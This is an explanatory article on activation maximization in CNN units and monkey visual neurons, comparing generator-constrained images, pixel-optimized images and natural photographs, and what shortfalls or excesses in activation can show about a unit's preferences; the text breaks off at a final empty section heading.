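# How strongly generator-made images activate CNN units and monkey neurons, compared with freely optimized pixels and natural photographs

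## Three kinds of image used to find what a unit responds to

Activation maximization is the search for an image that makes one chosen part of a visual system respond as strongly as possible. That part may be a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex or a unit in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of program widely used to classify images. Researchers run these searches to learn which visual features the part responds to. They can choose the photograph that produces the strongest response from a collection, create an image by adjusting pixels freely, or create one with a deep image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The resulting images look very different and may not activate the part equally strongly, so anyone comparing them has to decide what a difference in strength means.

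### Units, neurons and activation

A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a map of numbers, one for every position. The map is called a channel, and each entry in it is an artificial neuron. A unit can be either a channel or a neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this is usually the average over positions.

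The last layer of a classifier holds output units, each of which scores one category. CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier used throughout this literature, has 1,000 of them, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A final step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to picturing what networks respond to, warns that the easiest way to raise one category's probability is often to lower the other categories' scores. Searching for images that raise the raw score avoids this problem.

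A neuron in the visual cortex fires brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and its activation is its firing rate in a set window after an image appears. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, showed monkeys each image for 100 milliseconds, left the screen blank for 150 milliseconds, and averaged the firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. They recorded from V1, where cortical processing of vision begins, from V4, which is further along the pathway, and from PIT, the posterior part of the inferotemporal cortex (IT). An electrode often picks up several cells at once, as it did in most of their recordings, so "site" is often a safer word than "neuron". A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings and can drift over a session, whereas a CNN unit's activation stays the same.

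Neuroscientists have long treated the images that excite a neuron most as hypotheses about what it encodes, such as edges at a certain angle in V1 or faces in parts of IT. But as *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) points out, nobody can test every possible image, and experimenters have mostly chosen their pictures by intuition, earlier findings and luck. The pictures that work best can also be hard to interpret. In Wang and Ponce's example, a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and the whole scenes give little clue to what they share. An image built for that neuron might isolate the common element. Researchers call whatever in an image raises a unit's activation the unit's "preference." A unit may have more than one preference, in which case its single strongest image shows at most some of them.

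### Photographs, free pixels and generated images

The natural exemplar is the simplest of the three kinds of image. Researchers run every photograph in a dataset through the network, or show a selection to the animal, then rank the photographs by response and keep the top ones. These are real scenes, and the ranking also provides weaker and more varied examples, which optimization does not normally give. However, a photograph can contain several things that might activate the unit. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may respond to the mower, the grass or both, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) note in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They add that the most informative image may not be in the collection.

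Optimization removes the dependence on a collection. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the input is image $x$. The pixel-space optimum is then

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x),$$

where $x$ ranges over every image of the right size. This objective rules out almost nothing beyond pixel values that a screen could not display. A photograph of a dog is allowed, and so is a field of coloured static. In practice, searches of this sort tend to end in noise and fine repeating patterns to which the network responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images that exploit quirks of a network to produce a response no ordinary scene would justify.

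Researchers have tried to suppress the patterns with hand-designed methods, such as blurring the image between steps, penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting the image at random so that only features robust to small movements survive. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of such methods, several of them match only the local statistics of natural images and leave the overall layout unconstrained. With a penalty, the search maximizes activation minus the penalty, so the image it finds may activate the unit less than an image found without the penalty. A comparison with "the pixel optimum" therefore needs to specify which penalties, if any, were used.

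The third kind, the generator-constrained image, replaces these hand-made rules with a learned model of images. A generator $G$ takes a list of numbers $z$, called a code, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The search leaves the generator fixed and changes only the code:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} f(G(z)).$$

The image sought is $G(z^{*})$. This objective excludes images the generator cannot produce, however strongly they might activate the unit. Because every generated image is also an arrangement of pixels, none can activate the unit more strongly than the true pixel optimum.

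The limits can be tighter than the formula suggests. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced this method for CNN units, added a small penalty on large code values and clipped each value to a range based on the codes of real photographs. They also chose the search settings by how good the images looked. The generator might therefore have been able to produce images that activated the units more strongly, and the same applies to any search tuned for appearance.

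*Feature Visualization* places these kinds of image on a scale from free pixels to photographs, with learned generators close to the photographs. Images nearer the photograph end are more realistic, but it is harder to tell which features are there because the unit responds to them and which come only from the generator.

### DeePSim, BigGAN and diffusion models

Two generators account for most of the comparisons between generated images and other images. They differ in what their makers trained them to do.

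DeePSim comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. (The name, which they spell DeePSiM, first belonged to their training method.) They fed ImageNet photographs into AlexNet, a classifier nearly identical to CaffeNet, and read out the 4,096 values at a late layer called fc6. The generator's task was to rebuild the original photograph from those values alone. Its training error had three parts:

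- the difference between the rebuilt and original pixels;
- the difference between the features that a second, comparison network extracts from the two images;
- an adversarial term, which is large when a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, identifies the rebuilt picture as a fake.

Each term in the generator's training loss makes up for a weakness in the others. Pixel error alone gives blurred pictures, because the 4,096 values do not fix the exact position of every detail and the generator learns to average over the possibilities. Matching features alone leaves noise, because many unnatural images share the features of a natural one. The adversarial term favours the realistic images among those that match.

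A code for DeePSim is a list of 4,096 numbers, though Wang and Ponce estimate that only about 500 directions in the code space visibly change the picture. Codes taken from real photographs yield recognizable reconstructions. An activation search can also reach codes that no photograph produced, and the generator turns these into mixtures of contours, spots, colours and textures that often only hint at objects. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, count this as a strength because the generator can produce far more than whole, familiar things.

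Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) described BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. In a GAN, a generator and a discriminator train against each other. BigGAN's generator receives random numbers and a category label, and is trained to produce a picture that the discriminator classifies as a real ImageNet photograph of that category. It is not trained to reconstruct particular photographs. In the version that Wang and Ponce used, the generator's input, or code, has 256 numbers. Half of them encode the category, and a search may end at a point between two categories. The other half control features such as pose, size and viewing angle.

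BigGAN's pictures are close to photographic and usually show one main object. Brock and colleagues found dogs, which are common in ImageNet and defined largely by texture, much easier to generate than crowds. It is hard to generate pictures without any object using BigGAN.

Wang and Ponce compared the realism of the two generators' images using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of two batches of images are more alike. Against ImageNet photographs, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim about 197, and white noise about 416. DeePSim's images were less realistic, but the generator was more flexible. When Wang and Ponce searched each generator for codes that would reproduce randomly chosen photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce something object-like whatever the target.

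A diffusion model can serve the same purpose. It has learned to remove noise from photographs, and it draws a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) adjusted each step in the direction that raises a neuron's predicted response. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves these steps alone and searches for a text prompt from which a fixed diffusion model draws an image that strongly activates the chosen unit.

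### Searching with gradients and without them

For a CNN unit, a computer can calculate the gradient of the activation: for every pixel, how much a small change there would raise or lower $f(x)$. Gradient ascent moves the whole image a little way in the direction of increase and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

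where $\eta$ sets the step size. To search a generator instead, one carries the calculation a stage further back, through the image and into the code, and updates $z$. Neither the generator nor the network under study changes.

A unit's activation has many local maxima across the space of possible images, and the one gradient ascent approaches depends on the starting image. The "optimum" an experiment reports is therefore the best image found, and a different starting image, step size or stopping time could give a better one.

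An experimenter can't calculate a gradient for a living neuron, because that requires the strength of every connection between the eye and the cell, and an electrode records only the cell's response to the image on the screen. In principle, the experimenter could estimate the gradient by changing one number in the image at a time and recording the effect. But a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. At four images a second, roughly the pace of Wang and Ponce's recordings, a single step of gradient ascent would take more than 13 hours, even if the neuron's responses had no noise. Estimating the gradient over DeePSim's 4,096 code values instead would take about 17 minutes per step. A generator therefore both keeps the images natural and makes the search space small enough that an experimenter can hope to explore it in a recording session.

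Gradient-free methods make better use of the session by proposing whole batches of codes and learning from the scores. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this in alert macaques with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the codes that score best. In a later version, Rose and colleagues began with 30 random codes, used DeePSim to turn each into an image, showed the images to the monkey and recorded the site's firing rate for each. They then used the scores to propose new codes with an algorithm called CMA-ES, which can be pictured as a cloud of candidates that shifts and stretches towards the regions where scores have been high. The cycle then repeated with the new codes. Researchers call a full run an evolution. Because the loop needs only one score per image, it also works on CNN units, where researchers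 can try out the method and check the outcome.

Researchers can still use gradients if they build a model of the neuron. This encoding model is a network that they fit to the neuron's recorded responses until it can predict the response to new images. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues describe the usual design as a core, which extracts image features for all the neurons, and a readout, which converts those features into a prediction for each one. Because the model is a network, gradient ascent works on it, either over pixels or through a generator. The result is called the neuron's most exciting image, or MEI, although strictly it is the image that most excites the model. If the model has quirks that the neuron lacks, the image may depend on them, so the experimenter still has to show it to the animal.

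### Relative activation and the question it raises

Raw activations are hard to compare, because one unit's numbers may run to 5 and another's to 500. Xiao and Kreiman put them on a common scale by dividing by the best photograph. For an optimized image $\hat{x}$ and a photograph collection $D$,

$$\text{relative activation} = \frac{f(\hat{x})}{\max_{x \in D} f(x)}.$$

If the best photograph produces an activation of 40 and the optimized image produces 60, the optimized image has a relative activation of 1.5. An image with a relative activation above 1 is a super stimulus.

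The ratio depends on which photographs are in the collection. Adding photographs can raise the denominator but never lower it, so an image that activates a unit more than any of a thousand photographs may activate it less than the best of a million. Xiao and Kreiman used 1,431,167 photographs from ImageNet, which is easy with a CNN. A monkey would need more than four days of continuous viewing to see them all at four a second. Recordings therefore use far smaller sets, such as the 754 natural and artificial images with which Rose and colleagues characterized their sites, so a super stimulus for a neuron has passed a weaker test than one for a CNN unit. The ratio also depends on what level of response counts as zero. If the 60 and the 40 above were firing rates and the neuron fired at 20 with nothing on the screen, subtracting that background would change the ratio from 1.5 to 2.

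A generator-constrained image has a shortfall if it activates the unit less than a stated comparison image, and an excess if it activates the unit more. If a generated image reaches only 70% of the activation of the best pixel-optimized image, the generator may be unable to draw what the unit responds to, or the search may have stopped too early. The generated image may also contain the preferred feature in full, with the pixel image getting its extra activation from fine patterns that never occur in natural scenes. An excess over the best photograph is just as ambiguous. The generated image may show the preferred feature more purely or intensely than any photograph does, or it may activate the unit through something that plays little part in the unit's response to ordinary scenes. The activation figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it is unclear what, if anything, a shortfall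 or an excess reveals about the unit's preference.

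## What a difference in activation can prove in principle

Comparing a generated image with the pixel-space optimum has one outcome that logic guarantees. Let $X$ stand for all images of a given size with permitted pixel values, and $R$ for the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. Every image in $R$ is also in $X$, so

$$\max_{x \in R} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

At best, a generated image activates a unit as strongly as the strongest freely optimized pixel image. If the generator produces fairly natural images, even equal activation would be a coincidence, because the strongest pixel images tend to look nothing like photographs. Some shortfall is therefore expected even if the generated image shows the unit's preferred feature perfectly, so a shortfall alone is no evidence that the image lacks that feature.

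The guarantee holds only if both searches use the same pixel limits and the pixel search has no penalty. With a penalty, a generated image may activate the unit more than the pixel search's optimum does, even if both searches succeed.

The best photograph may activate a unit more or less than the best generated image, because a generator can't reproduce most photographs exactly and can produce many images that no collection contains. In Wang and Ponce's reconstruction test, the median correlation between the pixels of a photograph and those of its copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN, where a perfect copy would score 1.

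### Range gap and search gap

A generated image can fall short of the true pixel optimum because the generator can't produce a stronger image, or because the search didn't find one that the generator can produce. The range gap is the difference in activation between the true pixel optimum and the best image in the generator's range. The search gap is the difference between that best image and the one the search returned. If these three images produce activations of 100, 80 and 75, the range gap is 20 and the search gap is 5. A longer search could raise the activation to 80 at most, and going higher would require a different generator.

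Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, proved a bound that separates the two in a related problem. They wanted to recover an unknown image $x^{*}$ from a small number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its pixels. To do so, they searched a generator's codes for an image whose measurements matched. With enough random measurements, and with high probability, the recovered image $G(\hat{z})$ satisfies

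$$\|G(\hat{z}) - x^{*}\| \;\le\; 6 \min_{z} \|G(z) - x^{*}\| + 3\|\eta\| + 2\epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise in the measurements and $\epsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the best match. The first term depends on the distance between $x^{*}$ and the generator's range. More measurements can't remove it, a point that *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) also makes.

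Bora and colleagues then tested the sources of error separately. They first used targets that the generator had produced, so that a perfect answer was certain to exist. The search recovered these almost perfectly, which showed that it was working. Next they ran the search using every pixel of real images that were not in the generator's training data. For handwritten digits, an error of 0.005 per pixel remained, compared with about 0.009 when using only 100 measurements. For faces, the error was 0.020, compared with 0.028 with 500 measurements. They concluded that the main limit was the range of images the generator could produce, assuming that a search that succeeds on generated targets also succeeds on real ones.

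The same check can help in an activation search, but pixel distance alone doesn't determine how much activation is lost. If a unit's activation differs between any two images by at most $L$ times the distance between them, the range gap is at most $L$ times the distance from the optimum to the nearest image in the generator's range. When $L$ is large, the generator might produce an image that looks close to the optimum but activates the unit much less.

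A search gap can also appear without a range gap. Wang and Ponce simulated a bell-shaped response with a peak of 1.0, then warped the search space with an invertible network, which kept the peak reachable. The deeper they made the network, the lower the best activation they found, whether they searched with gradients or with CMA-ES.

Trying several search methods gives weaker evidence about which gap causes the difference. Wang and Ponce reached a median activation of 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.115 with BigGAN for units in ResNet-50, another image classifier, and in a version trained to resist adversarial examples. DeePSim reached higher activations with every gradient method they tried. A difference that persists across methods more probably comes from the range of images each generator can produce, although BigGAN's codes could be harder to search with any of these methods.

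The pixel search can fail too, and this may reverse the order of the results. Suppose that in the example with activations of 100, 80 and 75, the pixel search stops at 60. The pixel image's lead is then the range gap plus the generator's search gap minus the pixel search gap:

$$60 - 75 = 20 + 5 - 40 = -15.$$

The generated image's activation is 15 higher than that of the optimized pixel image, although much stronger pixel images exist. Every generated image is also a possible pixel image, so under equal conditions such a lead can only mean that the pixel search ended at least 15 below the true optimum. This is a particular risk without gradients, because a pixel search has many more numbers to adjust than a generator search. Xiao and Kreiman included raw pixels among the "generators" they compared.

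A generator with a wider range might close a range gap. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) uses generators that can produce any image, and these recovered images with features rare in the training data better than GANs did. Because such a generator excludes nothing, an activation search through it could end in the same static as a pixel search, unless a penalty or a well-chosen starting point keeps it near natural images. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposes two criteria for a generator, that it can produce every feasible image and that it produces none far from the images it is supposed to model. A generator with a range gap may fail the first criterion while meeting the second.

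### Why the best photograph and the ratio can shift

A larger collection can raise the best photograph's activation, but only slowly. Xiao and Kreiman found that in CaffeNet this activation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. For the goldfish output unit, the best of 10,000 random photographs reached 30.67 and the best in all of ImageNet reached 40.55. Their generated image reached 72.42, so its relative activation was 2.36 against the smaller collection and 1.79 against the larger.

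Between those two collections, each tenfold increase in photographs raised the maximum by about 4.6. At that rate, a collection would need about 13 trillion photographs to match the generated image. Two points are weak evidence for an extrapolation, but the estimate suggests how slowly larger collections would close a gap of this size.

The highest activation also depends on which photographs are in the collection. For units in later layers, Xiao and Kreiman found lower maxima among photographs from ten randomly chosen categories than among the same number drawn from all of ImageNet. Noise can inflate the highest response recorded from a neuron.

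Some researchers compare the generated image with a group of strongly activating photographs instead of the single best one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that when high activations are rare, photographs with activations above a chosen threshold tend to be only just above it. If high activations become rarer as quickly as they seem to in the goldfish figures, about 40% of the photographs above any high threshold have activations within 1 of it. The group's average is therefore lower than the best photograph's activation, so using the average makes the generated image's advantage look larger.

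Comparisons with the pixel optimum depend on the limits set on pixel values. For a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, doubling the permitted range on both sides of zero doubles the pixel optimum and leaves every photograph's activation unchanged. According to *Adaptive stimulus design for dynamic recurrent neural network models* (2016), a neuron always responds most strongly to a stimulus on the boundary of the allowed set if each neuron's output increases with its input and the connections converge from layer to layer. The size of the maximum then depends partly on where the experimenter set the boundary. CNNs need not meet these conditions, since many of their units output zero for all negative inputs. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015) holds the total energy of the image fixed, so that extra contrast alone can't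 raise the activation.

Where in the network researchers read the activation also matters. Xiao and Kreiman read the output units before the softmax. If the other 999 categories together contributed as much to the softmax as one category with a raw score of 15, the best goldfish photograph and the generated image would both have a probability within a billionth of 1, and their ratio would shrink from 1.79 to practically 1. Any increasing function of a single unit's activation preserves the order of two images, though it can change their ratio greatly. The softmax may change even the order, because it also depends on the other categories' scores.

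### A shortfall that measures what is missing

The meaning of a gap is easiest to see in invented units whose preferences are plain from their formulas. Imagine that an image has only two coordinates and that a unit computes

$$f(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2.$$

All images have length 1, so $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The image with the highest activation is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which gives $0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0$. If a generator can vary only the first coordinate and the second is fixed at zero, its best image is $(1, 0)$, with an activation of 0.8. The cosine of the angle between these two images is also 0.8. This cosine is a standard measure of similarity and equals 1 when the images point in the same direction.

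This match occurs because, when the weights and images of a linear unit all have length 1, the activation is the cosine between the image and the weights, and the weights are themselves the preferred image. The shortfall in activation therefore measures how far the generated image is from the preferred one, though it may understate the difference. The generated image keeps 80% of the activation even though it completely lacks the second coordinate, which makes up 36% of the preferred image's squared length.

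The fixed length is essential. If each coordinate could vary between 0 and 1, the optimum would be $(1, 1)$ for every linear unit with positive weights. The units $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ would both have a maximum activation of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and a minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$, even though they respond to $(1, 0)$ with 0.5 and 0.9 respectively.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a much broader result of this kind. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, and uses a rule to predict its response to any other image. For any such rule, some unit fits the same evidence but makes the rule wrong by at least half the distance between the two activations, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. The proof covers neural networks, including trained ones, and even functions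 that only ever increase. This is a worst-case result, so typical units may be more predictable, but a unit's strongest and weakest images alone cannot guarantee how it responds to others.

### A shortfall that misses almost nothing

Now take a unit that responds to a large shape, with strength $s$, and to a fine pattern, with strength $h$:

$$f = s + 3h.$$

Across photographs, $s$ varies from −1 to 1 but $h$ only from −0.05 to 0.05, so a photograph can produce an activation of at most $1 + 0.15 = 1.15$. With freely optimized pixels, $h$ can reach 1, which gives an activation of 4. A generator limited to the same ranges of $s$ and $h$ as the photographs can also reach only 1.15, 71% below the pixel optimum.

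Even so, its image omits very little of what determines the unit's responses to photographs. A quantity spread evenly from $-a$ to $a$ has variance $a^2/3$. If $s$ and $h$ vary independently and evenly over their ranges, $s$ contributes 0.333 to the variance of the activation and $3h$ contributes 0.0075. The shape alone therefore explains about 98% of the variance.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the limiting case, in which photographs don't vary along the extra direction at all. Let $w$ be a linear unit's weights and $u$ a direction for which $u \cdot x = 0$ in every natural image $x$. Adding any amount $k$ of $u$ to the weights changes none of the unit's responses to natural images:

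$$(w + ku) \cdot x = w \cdot x.$$

The pixel optimum, however, can grow without limit as $k$ increases. Tanay and colleagues tested this on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with $u$ as the direction in which the training images varied least. As they raised $k$ from 0 to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller changes along $u$ were enough to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7.

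Ordinary training can leave similar sensitivities. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks whose training data vary along only some directions. Training adjusts the weights only along those directions and leaves the rest at their random starting values, so the output can still change steeply in directions where the data don't vary. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the effect. The proof applies only to two-layer networks and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Real images come fairly close. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance.

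A feature that seldom varies may still matter, though. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing size is usually enough, but some insects have larger wings than the smallest birds, and telling those apart depends on whether the animal has a beak. In the invented unit, $h$ likewise determines which of two photographs with equal $s$ produces the stronger response. Whether $h$ counts as part of the unit's preference depends on whether the researcher wants to explain most of its responses or the differences between such photographs.

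### No shortfall, with half the preference missing

A unit that outputs the larger of two feature strengths,

$$f = \max(a, b),$$

has two preferences. If both strengths run from 0 to 1, the strongest activation from free pixels is 1. A generator that can produce $a$ but never $b$ also reaches 1. There is no shortfall, and yet $b$ will never appear, however many times researchers repeat the search.

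Repeated searches can reveal a unit's second preference only if the generator can produce it. Xiao and Kreiman optimized images for the same unit from different random starts, then blended the codes of two results. In CaffeNet's fc6 and fc8 layers, the halfway blend activated the unit less than either original did. The unit $\max(a, b)$ would behave this way if the generator could produce both features, because the midpoint between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the activation is 0.5 instead of 1. A unit with a single preference could also show this dip if its best images lie along a curve, because a straight line between two of them would pass through weaker images.

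Photographs can reveal the omission more directly. If many of the unit's top photographs don't contain $a$ at all, then the generated images are missing something, even though they activate the unit as strongly as possible.

### An excess that exaggerates a known feature

Finally, suppose that a unit responds only to the strength $t$ of a single feature, such as the curvature of an edge, so that $f = t$. The photographs reach $t = 3$ and the generator reaches $t = 5$. The generated image is a super stimulus with a relative activation of 1.67, and it exaggerates a feature that already drives the unit in photographs.

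A different unit could produce the same two activations. Let $f = t + 3h$, and let the best photograph have $t = 3$ and $h = 0$ while the generated image has $t = 2$ and $h = 1$. The activations are again 3 and 5, but the generated image now contains less of the photographic feature than the best photograph. It activates the unit more because it also contains a pattern that the photographs lack.

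In one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit an added component that stayed at zero for natural images and switched on only at activations above the natural maximum. Standard activation maximization without a generator then produced nearly identical images for all 512 units, though the network's classification accuracy did not change. A unit's responses to photographs therefore don't determine what kind of image might activate it more strongly than any photograph does.

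Even a simple preference for one feature can look different depending on how much of the feature's range the images cover. If the response peaks at $t = 5$ and then declines, photographs that only go up to $t = 3$ show a steady rise. Wang and Ponce found a related effect in monkeys when they varied the final BigGAN image of an evolution along many directions in code space. Of the directions that affected the response, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% a steady slope after successful evolutions, compared with 25% and 36% after unsuccessful ones. A steady slope may therefore mean only that the images tested had not reached the peak.

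### Evidence needed before a gap means "misses" or "distorts"

If a generated image activates a unit less than another image does, researchers need to know that the search gap is small before concluding that the generated image lacks a feature. It helps to repeat the search from many starting points and to check that it can recover targets the generator itself produced. Researchers then have to identify what the other image contains that the generated one lacks, and measure how much this affects the unit within the range found in photographs. In the unit $s + 3h$, moving $h$ across its natural range changes the activation by 0.3, whereas moving $s$ across its range changes it by 2. If the generated image and the other image activate the unit equally, researchers still need to look for top photographs that the generated images don't account for, or try a generator with a different range.

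It also helps to know how far each set of images departs from natural ones. Zhou and colleagues proved that, among all ways of choosing images that reach a given average activation, the one that stays closest to the natural distribution gives each image a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability among natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. They compared this with keeping only images above a threshold, in a two-dimensional simulation where both methods reached an average activation of 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted method ended up 0.51 from the natural distribution and the threshold method 0.62. Equal activations can therefore hide unequal departures from natural images.

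When a generated image activates a unit more strongly than photographs do, the interpretation depends on which feature produces the excess. The image can fairly be said to exaggerate what drives the unit in ordinary scenes if the unit's response to photographs already rises with that feature and keeps rising when researchers strengthen the feature alone. If the excess disappears when they remove a pattern that photographs hardly ever contain, and that pattern has little effect on the unit within its natural range, then the image misrepresents what drives the unit in ordinary scenes.

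## Search without gradients in CNN units

Xiao and Kreiman's test of XDream on CNN units appears to be the largest published comparison between generated images and photographs. XDream is the closed-loop method that Ponce and colleagues used in monkeys. CNN units can be tested indefinitely, so Xiao and Kreiman could run the search on roughly 2,800 of them and also measure each one's response to all 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. The search received only one activation per image, much as it would from an electrode.

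Xiao and Kreiman tested seven networks: CaffeNet, two versions of ResNet-v2, Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, and PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's design but was trained on photographs of scenes. In each network they tested about 100 units from each of an early, a middle, a late and an output layer (conv2, conv4, fc6 and fc8 in CaffeNet). Each search used 10,000 images, which a monkey could view in about 42 minutes at four a second. They then compared the best image of the last generation with the best of 10,000 random photographs and with the best in all of ImageNet.

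### One generation, step by step

The search began with 20 random DeePSim codes and ran for 500 generations. An earlier version of the study, Xiao and Kreiman's *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), gives the recipe for the genetic algorithm and its default settings:

1. DeePSim turns the 20 codes into 20 images, and the unit's activation for each image becomes that code's score.
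2. The algorithm converts the scores $y_i$ into weights, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the 20 scores:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\,(y_i - y_{\min})}{\sigma_y}\right).$$

3. For each new code it draws two parents, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It may draw the same code twice.
4. The new code takes a random half of its 4,096 numbers from one parent and the rest from the other.
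5. The algorithm picks half of those numbers at random and adds a small random amount to each, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A code that scores one standard deviation above another is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely to become a parent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes selection equally strict for a unit whose activations reach 5 and one whose activations reach 500.

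No code passes unchanged into the next generation, so the last generation may not contain the strongest image of the run. In the monkey experiments, by contrast, Ponce and colleagues kept the ten best codes from each generation of 40. Xiao and Kreiman found that the search worked about equally well over a wide range of settings. Mixing the two parents made little difference. Without the random changes in step 5, the search did badly because it could only recombine parts of the 20 starting codes.

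### The goldfish and honeycomb units

The activation of CaffeNet's goldfish output unit rose quickly and levelled off around generation 300, after about 6,000 images. It ended at 72.42. The ImageNet photograph that activated the unit most, a picture of a goldfish, reached 40.55, so the relative activation was 1.79.

Ponce and colleagues had earlier run the method on the honeycomb unit in the same layer. Their generated image activated the unit about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph did.

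The exact sizes of these ratios have limited meaning for output units, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Adding 10 to all 1,000 scores would change none of the classifier's decisions and would leave the generated image's lead for goldfish at 31.87 points, but it would change the ratio to 82.42/50.55, or 1.63.

The generated images look little like photographs. For the loudspeaker unit, the photograph that activates it most shows a loudspeaker. The generated image, which is the strongest known for this unit, has features reminiscent of a loudspeaker but doesn't form a realistic object. This resemblance doesn't establish that those features produce the extra activation.

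### Which layers exceeded the best photograph

In 26 of the 28 layers, the generated images activated the units, taken together, significantly more than the best photograph in ImageNet, though some individual units fell short. The generated images easily beat the photographs in all four CaffeNet layers and all four PlacesCNN layers, even though DeePSim was trained on ImageNet's pictures of objects and PlacesCNN on scenes. A DeePSim generator that Xiao and Kreiman trained on scenes worked about as well as the original on both networks.

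The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the generated images did not activate units significantly more than the best of 10,000 random photographs did (p = 0.2 and p = 0.09, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of a difference). In the early layer of Inception-v4, the difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.01). DeePSim may be unable to generate what these units respond to, or the search may have missed it. The control experiments don't show which explanation is right, because Xiao and Kreiman ran them on CaffeNet and on the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

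Relative activation was highest in the late layers of every network, and in most networks the middle layers also exceeded the early and output layers. Xiao and Kreiman saw the same advantage for fc6 over conv2 and fc8 with generators built on other layers, from conv4 to fc8, which suggests that the advantage doesn't arise just because DeePSim works from fc6 features. The ratio may be high in late layers partly because the comparison photographs are weak. ImageNet has about 1,400 pictures of each category, and training pushes an output unit's score up on pictures of its own category. Nobody collected photographs to suit a particular fc6 unit, so the best one in ImageNet may be further from that unit's maximum.

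### What the raw-pixel control measures

Xiao and Kreiman also ran the search without a generator, using the pixel values as the code. In most of the layers they tested, the resulting images activated the units much less than DeePSim's images did, but in conv2 both activated them equally strongly.

The raw-pixel search could have produced DeePSim's best image but didn't find it. Its poor result on late units therefore comes from the search, not from a limit on how strongly freely chosen pixels can activate those units.

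Searching raw pixels is harder partly because there are 196,608 values to adjust, against 4,096 in a code, with only 10,000 activations to guide the search. But the number of values can't be the whole explanation, because another generator Xiao and Kreiman tested, which works from AlexNet's 64,896 conv4 features, did about as well as the fc6 version. The effect of a random change on the image probably matters more. Changing thousands of separate pixels adds static, to which late units respond little, so the 20 scores in a generation hardly differ in any useful way. A change to a DeePSim code alters contours, textures and colours, and some of these changes raise the activation enough for the algorithm to select them.

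The results from other generators fit this account. Xiao and Kreiman compared eight generators, each trained to reconstruct photographs from a different AlexNet layer. Those using conv4 and higher layers mostly performed about equally well, and better than those using lower layers, although the fc8 generator did slightly worse than the other higher-layer ones.

Conv2 is an easier target because each of its units responds to only a small part of the image. With CaffeNet's filter sizes, that part is 51 by 51 pixels, or 7,803 colour values. Random changes to a patch that small can produce a simple texture or a coloured edge. The tie between pixels and generators in conv2 doesn't show that either search reached the maximum, since both could have stopped a similar distance below it.

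The raw-pixel control justifies using a generator when an experimenter has only 10,000 images and no gradients. It doesn't show how much activation a unit loses because the generator can't produce some images. Measuring that loss requires a pixel search that comes close to the unit's true maximum.

### Starting from the best photographs

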